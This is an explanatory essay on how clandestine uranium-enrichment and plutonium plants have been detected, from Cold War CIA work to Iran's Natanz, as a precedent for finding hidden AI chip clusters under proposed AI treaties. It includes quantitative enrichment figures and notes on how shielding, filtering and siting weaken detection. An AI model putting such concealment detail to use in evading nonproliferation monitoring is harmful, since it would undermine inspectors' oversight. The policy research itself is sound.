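# Finding clandestine nuclear facilities as a precedent for finding hidden AI clusters

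## Why the search for secret nuclear plants is compared with the search for hidden AI clusters

A state that wants to make nuclear weapons in secret has to build plants to produce the explosive material, and other states have been trying to find such plants since the 1940s. They found some during construction and others years afterward, and they learned of a few only when the owner chose to show them. AI policy researchers now face the similar problem of how one government could tell whether another is running a hidden AI cluster, a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run or service. In both cases, the searcher is looking for an undeclared facility, one that its owner has not reported to those entitled to know about it. The searcher has to rely on signatures, which are outward traces such as heat, power lines, purchases or staff.

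### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Lack of this material is the main obstacle to building a bomb, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009).

About 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is U-238. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20% U-235, and weapons typically use about 90%. To produce HEU, a state must mine ore, mill it into an oxide, convert the oxide into a gas and run the gas through an enrichment plant, which separates the isotopes by their 1.3% difference in mass. Older plants used gaseous diffusion, pumping the gas through thousands of porous barriers. Newer ones use gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive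 Materials*, an appendix to a 2005 study by the US National Academies, reports that centrifuges need only a twentieth to a thirtieth of the electricity that diffusion does.

Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, so this route requires a reactor and then a reprocessing plant, where workers chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and extract the plutonium chemically. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely behind heavy shielding. The reactors that states built for this purpose produced from 20 to more than 4,000 megawatts of heat. Each megawatt sustained for a day yields a little under one gram of weapon-grade plutonium. A 25-megawatt reactor, about the size of North Korea's at Yongbyon, can therefore make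 about 5.5 kilograms in a year if it runs at full power for 250 days.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), roughly what a state needs for a first weapon. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* estimates what it would take to produce ten significant quantities a year. Producing either material at that rate would use 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium. Plutonium would also require a reactor giving off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites would detect. HEU would require around 10,000 centrifuges, which would occupy 10,000 square metres of floor and draw about 300 kilowatts, no more space or power than many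 ordinary commercial buildings use.

### What the inspectors check

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept its "safeguards" on all their nuclear material. The system resembles a financial audit. The state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors weigh, sample and measure the material and compare the results with the state's records. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The traditional aim was to detect the loss of one significant quantity soon enough to act, which meant within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

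An audit of this kind can establish that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete, and for two decades the agency hardly tried to check for completeness. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) give three reasons in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*. Officials believed that the methods of the time would not let inspectors detect a secret programme with no links to declared plants. Governments would not have tolerated "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" looking for one. And the agency assumed that states would pass on anything they discovered through their own intelligence. The rules did allow "special inspections" at undeclared places, but the agency could ask for one only if it knew which place to inspect.

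In Iraq, inspectors had regularly checked the declared nuclear material but missed a secret weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, they were given sweeping new powers and found hidden enrichment work and a weapon design effort. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA team, as saying that the main declared site, the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, turned out to be far larger than the three or four buildings inspectors had visited before the war.

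The agency could make some changes under its existing powers, such as using satellite imagery and environmental sampling, which means testing dust, air, water or surface swipes for traces of nuclear work. Others needed new legal authority, which came with the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement whose standard text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. According to IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, a state that accepts the protocol must report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and on its nuclear-related manufacture and trade. It must also let inspectors into places beyond the declared facilities, generally at 24 hours' notice.

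By the end of June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to IAEA figures. Having a protocol in force does not show that a state's declarations are complete. The agency draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, only after a long evaluation. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states by June 2026, while 63 others with both agreements in force were still under evaluation. Nearly thirty years after the protocol's approval, inspectors still cannot give that assurance for close to half of the states that have granted them its wide rights of access.

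Carlson and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect the agency to find undeclared activities without help. Information from other states was very important in most, and perhaps all, of the non-compliance cases so far.

### How a secret site comes to light

Searchers first need a lead on where to look. The National Academies regarded national technical means as the principal source of evidence on secret production. These are a state's own satellites and other sensors, which it uses without the observed state's consent. Uranium mines, reactors and diffusion plants are easy to spot in overhead imagery, but a centrifuge hall inside an ordinary industrial building is much harder. Intelligence agencies also intercept communications, which may reveal an attempt to import uranium secretly or show that certain people are working together.

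Human sources include defectors, travellers and people inside the programme. Making bomb material takes a lot of staff, and just one of them talking can be enough to expose the programme. South Africa's secret weapons programme, which produced six bombs, reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life and never more than 300 at once. The academies estimated that even an experienced state would need several hundred. Trade records can also lead to a site, because a state that cannot make special materials and components at home has to buy them abroad.

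Inspections mostly confirm a suspicion. Swipe samples from a wall or a tank can show that someone enriched uranium in a building, and to what level. Sampling the air across a whole country to find that building is far less promising, at least for centrifuge plants. A state may refuse inspections, but the academies expected other governments to treat refusal as an admission of guilt when the accusers had made a serious case. An innocent state can clear its name by allowing an inspection.

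That last point matters because searches also produce false alarms, which are sites that outsiders wrongly identify as secret facilities. If a method produces many of them, the people who have to follow them up will soon lose patience. The other measure of a search is the detection delay, the time from the start of construction until outsiders identify what the facility is for.

### What an AI cluster consists of

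The main components of an AI cluster are its chips, usually Nvidia graphics processors or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Fast networking connects the chips so they can work together on one job. They use a lot of electricity, almost all of which turns into heat, so the building needs a large power supply and enough cooling equipment to match. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure clusters in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which draws roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts including its supporting equipment.

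Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the largest AI data centers through satellite images and permits. It counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings need not be networked, so one data center can hold more than one cluster. In late November 2026 the largest by power was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. The largest by computing capacity was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the power figures. The 96 sites in Epoch's data have a total capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

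A centrifuge plant's power use is tiny by comparison. The 300 kilowatts that would enrich enough uranium for ten bombs a year would run only 200 to 300 H100s. But nobody is hiding the giant AI sites, and the clusters that searchers need to find may be much smaller.

### Who would want to find a hidden one

How much smaller depends on what the searcher is trying to prevent. The most demanding case is an international agreement that limits AI training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Their draft sets two compute thresholds, measured in floating-point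 operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and ban larger ones. The upper threshold is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computation.

A cluster of roughly 1,000 H100s could break such a rule. If each chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, the cluster would reach 10^24 operations in about a month. It would draw 1 to 1.5 megawatts, a few times as much as the centrifuge plant and about a thousandth as much as New Carlisle. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would need around five years.

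The parties would also need to detect a secret project quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a secret project that went undetected for a year could undo the agreement. They propose locating chips by combining supply-chain tracking, state intelligence, monitoring of power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections on demand, which are similar to the methods used to find secret nuclear plants.

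Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks that match what nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness. The first is to check that declared uses of AI chips are what their owners say they are. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or in hidden ones. They rank the evidence differently from nuclear inspectors, though, putting whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among the main layers of verification and treating satellite images as a less robust supplement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory than depend on finding secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and because developers may learn to spread one training run over many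 scattered sites.

Besides checking compliance with an agreement, a state may want to find hidden clusters to deter a rival's project. Threatening sanctions, sabotage or force does little to deter a rival that believes nobody can find its cluster. Even the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose provides for disrupting the development of superintelligence if other pressure fails.

Officials who enforce export controls have the most immediate interest, because their rules already exist. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to over a dozen countries. For these officials, a hidden cluster would be where smuggled chips ended up, and finding it would show which sales had been diverted.

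All of these searchers would have one advantage over their nuclear predecessors, because a cluster of any size uses far more power for its floor area than a centrifuge hall. But no treaty obliges states to declare their clusters to one another, so no inspector has a right to enter. A swipe sample from a server rack carries no trace of what the chips have computed, and thousands of lawful buildings hold similar equipment. The question is which of the sources that exposed secret nuclear plants, such as imagery, intercepts, informants and purchase records, would also expose a hidden cluster, how long after construction began, and with how many false alarms.

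## Why centrifuge plants are harder to detect than gaseous-diffusion plants

Centrifuge and gaseous-diffusion plants both process uranium hexafluoride (UF6) gas and make the same product. They differ in how much separation they get from each pass of the gas, and most of what an outsider could see or measure depends on that difference.

### How the two processes separate uranium

A diffusion plant is a long chain of stages. In each one, a compressor pushes UF6 gas against a porous barrier. Molecules containing U-235 are slightly lighter than those containing U-238, so they move about 0.4% faster on average and are slightly more likely to get through. The gas that passes the barrier goes forward to the next stage, and the rest goes back to the previous one. Compression heats the gas, so every stage also needs cooling.

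A centrifuge is a hollow cylinder spinning in a vacuum inside a casing. As Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *Physics Today*, explain, the spin presses the heavier molecules more strongly against the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis richer in U-235. The ratio of the two isotopes at the axis differs from the ratio at the wall by a factor of

exp(ΔM·v² / 2RT)

where ΔM is the difference in molecular weight, v is the speed of the rotor's wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. For a wall speed of 500 metres a second at room temperature, the factor is about 1.16. A circulation along the length of the rotor multiplies the effect by carrying lighter gas to one end and heavier gas to the other, where scoops draw off the two streams. One machine handles only milligrams of gas a second, so operators connect many of them in a cascade, in parallel to increase the flow and in series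 to raise the enrichment.

A stage's performance is usually measured by its separation factor, which is the ratio of U-235 to U-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. Wood and colleagues put it at 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges and at no more than 1.004 for diffusion. The gains multiply from stage to stage. Natural uranium has about 1 atom of U-235 for every 140 of U-238, while 90% enriched uranium has 9 for every 1, so a cascade has to raise the ratio about 1,260 times. At 1.004 a stage, that takes at least ln(1,260)/ln(1.004), or roughly 1,800 stages. At 1.2 it takes about 39, in line with the 30 to 40 that Wood and colleagues give for first-generation centrifuges.

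A diffusion plant also has to move far more gas than a centrifuge plant. The separation a stage achieves per kilogram of gas grows roughly with the square of the separation factor minus one, so a stage with a factor of 1.004 must process about 2,500 times as much gas as one with a factor of 1.2 to do the same work. Compressors must recompress all of that gas at every barrier, which uses most of the plant's electricity.

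### How much enrichment one bomb takes

The standard measure of enrichment is the separative work unit (SWU). It is not a unit of energy. It measures how far a plant has pulled the isotopes apart, whatever machines it used, and the formula is

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste (known as tails) and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. V is a "value function" that the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

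V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope.

Producing 25 kilograms of 90% highly enriched uranium takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU) if the feed is natural uranium at 0.711% U-235 and the tails contain 0.3%. The U-235 going in must equal the U-235 coming out, so the feed is 25 × (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or 5,456 kilograms, and the tails are 5,431 kilograms. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then adding the product and tails and subtracting the feed, gives 44 + 31,342 − 26,565, or about 4,800 SWU.

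*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) gives nearly the same figure, 4,750 SWU, with slightly richer tails. A plant could supply this in a year with about 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani design that yields 5 SWU a year per machine. Better machines would greatly reduce the number needed, since the TC-12, made by the European company Urenco, yields about 40 SWU a year, and a 12-metre American machine about 300.

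A state that already has reactor fuel needs far fewer centrifuges. Habib calculates that producing the same 25 kilograms from uranium enriched to 4.4% takes 1,500 SWU, or 300 P-2s. About 160 machines are enough if the operator accepts wasting feed by leaving 2% in the tails.

Diffusion uses roughly 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU; Habib uses the higher figure. Producing 4,800 SWU in a year would therefore take an average of 1.3 to 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,000 H100 chips with their supporting equipment. Estimates for centrifuges vary more. Habib cites about 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU as typical, which would mean 55 kilowatts, but also allows 200 watts for each P-2 centrifuge, which would mean 200 kilowatts for the plant. The National Academies' estimate of 300 kilowatts for ten times as much HEU implies only 30 kilowatts. Even the highest of these estimates is about a seventh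 of the power diffusion would need.

### Why Oak Ridge was so large

On these figures, a one-bomb diffusion plant would draw no more power than a large office building. The famous diffusion plants were much larger. K-25, which the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres (18 hectares) under a single roof. By 1945 it was using nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) gives these figures for K-25 in a passage that the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes. K-25 was the largest industrial building in the world when it was built, and according to IEER (2005), a US research institute, the government chose Tennessee partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority's coal and hydroelectric plants could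 supply the power.

Diffusion at Oak Ridge used so much power partly because the United States wanted a large arsenal. By the late 1950s it was drawing about 2,000 megawatts, enough for about 7 million SWU a year at 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. If all of that had gone into weapon-grade uranium, it would have produced some 1,450 lots of 25 kilograms a year.

The other reason is that diffusion scales down badly. A plant for one bomb a year would still need at least 1,800 stages, each with a barrier, a compressor, a cooler and seals against a corrosive gas. The figure of 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU is for large industrial plants with efficient machinery. Thousands of small compressors would probably use more energy per SWU, so 1.3 megawatts is best treated as a lower bound on the small plant's power demand. A centrifuge cascade scales down well because each machine is small and a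 short chain of them reaches weapon grade.

### How the CIA measured Soviet diffusion plants

A diffusion plant's output depends directly on its electricity supply, so in the 1950s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to estimate Soviet production of bomb material by working out how much power reached the plants. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, the CIA analyst Lowenhaupt describes how a colleague did this from a magazine photograph.

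In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, showed Lowenhaupt a picture of the Urals power network's control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A wall diagram in the room showed generating stations, substations and transmission lines, but the censor had taped over the names and meters. Reeves recognised one long board as the Kama hydroelectric station because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of how its lines connected. Starting from that station, he matched the rest of the diagram against 103 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs.

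Reeves solved one of the last puzzles using a book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals. The book gave the length of a new power line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the power line's starting point and found that it ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant.

In April 1959, Reeves estimated the power supply to that plant at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site in July, and analysts concluded from the pictures that the estimate was only about 10% too high. The estimate was impressive, but the CIA already knew about the plant.

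Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes how the CIA needed people who had been nearby to find an atomic site near Tomsk, in Siberia. The U-2's best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide, and Tomsk was at the limit of its range, so the pilot could not search the area. As evidence, the CIA had a fur hat and three reports from Germans who had lived there. One of the Germans, a tailor who had been a prisoner of war, said that some 12,000 convict labourers had passed through a nearby camp in the spring of 1949 to work in a fenced-off area. His Russian supervisor had told him it was to be an atomic plant.

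In 1956 a CIA officer obtained the hat, which belonged to another former resident, and sent it for analysis. The outside carried 50 parts per billion of uranium, slightly enriched in U-235. It had no detectable U-236, so the uranium had not come from fallout or been through a reactor. Lowenhaupt aimed the flight at the tailor's fence. On 21 August 1957 the U-2 photographed four working diffusion buildings and a fifth under construction, in a complex with its own power station of about 400 megawatts. The diffusion plant was about a sixth the size of Oak Ridge's and was detected seven or eight years after the labourers arrived.

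Satellites helped analysts find enrichment plants faster, but analysts still could not be sure what was happening inside. The National Academies report that US intelligence identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first nuclear test in 1964. Analysts underestimated the plant's capacity and thought it would need three more years to start up, but it supplied the highly enriched uranium for that test.

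### The change that US intelligence missed

According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre for producing plutonium or HEU by 1965. It also had reasonably accurate figures for the diffusion plants' power consumption, but it did not know how efficiently they used that power, so its estimates of their output remained very uncertain.

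US intelligence had also failed to notice that the Soviet Union was switching to centrifuges. A pilot centrifuge plant started up in 1957 at Novouralsk, which the CIA called Verkh-Neyvinsk, and was already running while Reeves was tracing the site's power lines. The first part of a much larger plant opened there by 1962, and all of it was working by 1964. In July 1964, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion complex was so big.

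The Soviet authorities worked hard to keep their use of the centrifuge secret. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on it as a prisoner, went home and patented the design in the West, the authorities chose not to object because a protest would have revealed that they were using it.

Reeves's method could not have exposed the change. At 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, centrifuges could do all the work of a 1,000-megawatt diffusion plant on 40 megawatts, and his estimate had a margin of error of 150 megawatts. That margin is 750 times the power drawn by a small plant of 1,000 P-2s, which is 200 kilowatts. Novouralsk was an easy place to hide centrifuges, because the diffusion plant next door accounted for the guards, power lines and uranium deliveries. A plant built elsewhere would lack that cover, but analysts would also have less reason to look there.

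### Heat

Diffusion plants turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which civilian satellites can detect. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, found that even low-resolution thermal images from Landsat-5 revealed the raised roof temperatures of large working diffusion plants. They also used declassified spy-satellite images to show that newer commercial satellites with one-metre resolution would detect the vapour plumes from large cooling towers.

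Soviet planners worried about such plumes from the beginning. According to Bukharin, Igor Kurchatov, the atomic project's scientific director, asked in 1945 to move the first plutonium complex to a lakeside site so that it would not need cooling towers, because their steam would reveal it.

Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, looked more closely at archived Landsat images of the diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. He concluded that for most of the year, analysts could very likely tell in clear weather that such a plant was operating. Comparing the roofs of neighbouring process buildings might also show when one had shut down, but his data were not good enough to be sure. He thought the method too vulnerable to countermeasures to be used alone, even for very large plants, and recommended using it to trigger inspections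 or reduce their number.

These studies were about how to tell whether a known plant was running, which would be necessary to verify a treaty banning the production of bomb material. Bernstein counted only five plants in the world to which the method might apply. Searching a whole country for an unknown plant is harder, because steelworks, smelters and power stations also have hot roofs.

Wood and colleagues conclude that infrared imaging cannot detect a centrifuge plant. They compare power use per square metre of floor, which affects thermal detection more than total power use does. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre, while a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, comparable to a building where people prepare and serve food. The midday sun can deliver around 1,000 watts to every square metre of roof.

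### Size, sound and magnetic fields

Habib estimates that a plant with 1,000 P-2s would cover about 500 square metres. The National Academies allow about a square metre per machine, which would double that, but either figure is less than 1% of the area of K-25. Kemp writes that such a plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, so it might not need a new power line. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, for as little as $20 million in 2014. A whole weapons programme needs more people, but they need not all work in one place.

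Satellite images become useful only after someone has supplied a plant's location, as an opposition group did for Natanz in Iran. Habib notes that images with one-metre resolution show the production areas of Pakistan's Kahuta plant well enough to estimate its capacity.

Habib examined whether the magnetic fields of centrifuge motors could be used to detect a centrifuge plant. He modelled the motors' coils, which carry alternating current, as simple magnetic loops. The field from such a loop falls with the cube of the distance. Measurements on a small computer fan gave an exponent of 2.9, close to the predicted 3.

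The combined field from a plant's centrifuges grows only with the square root of their number, because their motors are out of step with one another. Ten times as many machines therefore produce a field only about 3.2 times as strong. Lightning around the world also creates constant background noise at the same frequencies. Allowing for noise at two American locations and some simple filtering, Habib found that a detector would have a range of 1 to 2.1 kilometres for 1,000 unshielded P-2 centrifuges, and 1.4 to 3.1 kilometres for 10,000.

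Metal casings shorten these distances greatly. Behind 10 millimetres of aluminium, the range for 1,000 machines falls to between 70 and 150 metres, and behind 50 millimetres it is less than 10 metres. Casings this thick are plausible, since North Korea had ordered aluminium tubes 52 millimetres thick that a Western official considered suitable for the purpose. Burying the plant would make little difference unless it were at least 30 or 40 metres down. Habib also tested whether the equipment that drives the motors leaves a recognisable trace on the mains supply. With one small motor and a detector about two feet away, noise on the line rose across a broad range of frequencies but showed no peak at the motor's own frequency.

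The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to detect centrifuges by their sound. *Nuclear Sleuthing* (Cusmariu, 2006), an article in an internal newsletter that became public in 2018, explains that centrifuges make a very steady tone. Russia had allowed someone to film inside the Novouralsk plant, and the soundtrack had a peak at 1,398 hertz, which corresponds to about 84,000 revolutions a minute. The NSA built software to look for such tones in the background of intercepted telephone calls. The caller would have to be in or near the plant, and noise from other machinery would make the tone harder to pick out. When the article was written, the search had found "no convincing evidence".

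### Leaks from the plant

Enrichment plants also release small amounts of uranium. A particle of enriched uranium is strong evidence because it does not occur naturally, and the Tomsk hat is an example of how useful such a trace can be. But most pipes in a centrifuge plant run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak lets air in and hardly any gas out. Each centrifuge also holds only a few grams of gas.

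The National Academies draw on a 1999 study in which an IAEA group with members from 26 states estimated that a centrifuge plant making 25 kilograms of HEU a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of HEU a year. Even at the highest release rate, a network of 26 air-sampling stations across a million square kilometres of the Middle East would have a good chance of detecting the plant in only a tiny fraction of that area. Wood and colleagues similarly put the limit of detection at a few kilometres.

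Diffusion plants release much more uranium than centrifuge plants do. Reprocessing plants give off the radioactive gas krypton-85, which only extreme measures such as freezing it out of the exhaust will trap. The IAEA group thought that a sampler could detect krypton from a small reprocessing plant more than 100 kilometres away, so the same 26 stations would probably be enough to find one in the parts of the region able to support such a plant.

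### Looking for the conversion plant instead

Centrifuges need UF6, and the plant that makes it may be easier to find than the centrifuges. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, notes that inspectors can monitor declared conversion plants, which turn uranium into UF6. If they do this thoroughly, a state with secret centrifuges has to buy the gas on the black market or build a secret conversion plant. Finding such a plant would strongly suggest secret enrichment.

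Conversion plants carry UF6 above atmospheric pressure, so their leaks go outward. The gas reacts with moisture in the air:

UF6 + 2H2O → UO2F2 + 4HF

The first product, uranyl fluoride, forms fine particles that can stay aloft for days. It can serve as a marker because it comes from human activity, whereas the uranium in ordinary dust is usually an oxide. Detecting uranium alone is not enough, because dust contains it too and the conversion plant does not change its isotopes.

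Kemp modelled a plant supplying enough UF6 for 25 kilograms of HEU a year. He based its leak rate on an American plant from the 1960s, which lost about 0.24 grams of uranium for every kilogram it processed. At that rate, the modelled plant would release about 10 grams of UF6 a day. He simulated how the plume would spread from an airport in central Texas, using weather records from January 2003. At 200 to 300 kilometres, uranyl fluoride made up about one part per billion of the dust that a filter would collect in city air. Detection beyond 400 kilometres would require sensitivity to 0.1 parts per billion. Many methods for analysing air samples can reach those levels, which would extend the search from a few kilometres to a few hundred.

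The calculation also implies a tradeoff for anyone hiding a plant: an operator can use fewer centrifuges by leaving more U-235 in the tails, but this requires more feed, so at a constant leakage rate the conversion plant releases more. Kemp gives three cases for 25 kilograms of HEU, and the last column of the table adds the number of P-2 machines needed for each case, at 5 SWU per machine.

| U-235 left in tails | Separative work (SWU) | Natural uranium feed (kg) | P-2 centrifuges for one year |
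|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 7,000 | 3,700 | 1,400 |
| 0.32% | 4,700 | 5,700 | 940 |
| 0.60% | 3,500 | 20,000 | 700 |

Halving the number of machines multiplies the feed by more than five.

Kemp called for more research before anyone judged whether the method would work. The leakage rate comes from a single old plant, and he did not know whether that plant filtered its air. A well-designed plant would keep the building slightly below atmospheric pressure and pass most of the contaminated air through filters. He also assumed that no lawful conversion plant in the region was releasing uranyl fluoride, and he could not identify an analytical method certain to detect so little of it among so much other dust.

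Accidents would release far more. In Kemp's simulation, a 200-kilogram spill produced readily measurable concentrations 400 to 800 kilometres away. But a secret plant may never have such an accident. One American plant filled about 11,600 cylinders and lost the entire contents of one. A secret plant would fill about one cylinder a year, so at the same rate per cylinder it would have a comparable accident once in 10,000 years. Inexperienced workers would presumably have accidents more often, though Kemp found no data to estimate how much more often.

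### Whether better sensors could close the gap

In 2005 the National Academies judged that inspectors could not reliably detect secret centrifuge plants over large areas at reasonable cost. They thought air sampling would be practical only for areas as small as the Korean peninsula, unless the analysis of uranium particles improved substantially. They also considered it highly unlikely that a state wanting to make HEU in secret would choose diffusion if it could obtain centrifuges. The relative ease of detecting diffusion plants therefore does little to help inspectors find secret HEU production.

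Kemp was gloomier in his 2014 article, arguing that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. He drew on the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries and on once-secret British and American studies. He wrote that detecting a secret programme was "enormously difficult". In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty was running a research programme competently, which Libya and possibly Iraq had failed to do. He concluded that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

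*Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) reviewed the prospects for detecting nuclear work through its traces in the environment. Nobody had yet deployed a robust system, which Kemp attributed to cost, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about signal strength, and the ease of countermeasures. He thought research could improve the odds of detection, but that verifying nuclear agreements would have to depend on other methods over the long term.

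Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016), in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, were somewhat more hopeful. They accepted that centrifuge plants have weak physical signatures, but expected better commercial satellite images and the rapid growth of open-source information to help the IAEA. They also saw promise in atom trap trace analysis, a laboratory technique that catches and counts individual atoms of a rare isotope. But the technique works best on noble gases such as krypton, which centrifuges don't release, so it would mainly help to find reprocessing plants.

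## Iran: how Natanz and Fordow were found

Western governments identified Iran's first two centrifuge plants while both were still under construction. Centrifuges give off too little heat, sound or gas for distant sensors to detect, so governments relied on informants, purchase records and satellite pictures of the building work.

### Natanz, 2000 to 2003

The first plant is in the desert near Natanz, in central Iran. According to the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group tied to the opposition People's Mojahedin (MEK), two Iranian companies began building it around the middle of 2000 (Jafarzadeh, 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*). Iran's atomic energy organisation disguised the plant as a project to stop the desert from spreading and ran it through Kala-Electric, a front company in Tehran. It told local officials so little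 that it got into a dispute with the governor's office in Kashan, and a visiting deputy governor of the province could not get in.

US intelligence probably suspected Natanz by late 2001. In December 2002 the journalist Mark Hibbs reported that American analysts had been growing more confident for about a year that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant there. They had high-resolution reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. Hibbs's sources told him that around mid-2002 the IAEA received some of these findings, including the exact coordinates, and assigned a few staff to study commercial satellite photographs of the site. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, quotes the report in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) and adds that the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed the date of the briefing.

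The source of the Americans' first lead is less certain. Lewis suspects it was Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran to sell centrifuge technology. The writer Ron Suskind reported that US intelligence recruited Tinner in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Such a source could have revealed that Iran was buying centrifuges even if he didn't know where Iran planned to put them, and analysts would then have had a reason to look for large new excavations.

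On 14 August 2002, the NCRI publicly disclosed the location of Natanz, the cover story, and the front company's address and director. It also correctly described a heavy-water plant under construction at Arak, which raised the suspicion that Iran planned a reactor suited to making plutonium. But the group got the purpose of Natanz wrong. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the NCRI had called the site a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory, and a plant that only makes reactor fuel does not enrich uranium. Jafarzadeh did not mention centrifuges or enrichment there in his published remarks.

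The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used the exiles' information to locate both sites and buy satellite images of them. CNN reported the findings on 12 December. The Institute's analysts recognised the heavy-water plant at Arak from the satellite image. From the image of Natanz and "other sources", they judged that the site might hold an enrichment plant, and that the buildings suited centrifuges best. They thought a fuel fabrication plant was unlikely. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) credits Corey Hinderstein of the Institute with being the first to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant.

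Iran had told the IAEA's general conference in September that it planned nuclear power stations and fuel-cycle facilities, but it did not offer access to these two sites. It cancelled a visit by ElBaradei in December and let him in the following February. Baragona reported for Voice of America that month that Iran had confirmed that both sites existed but described them as civilian.

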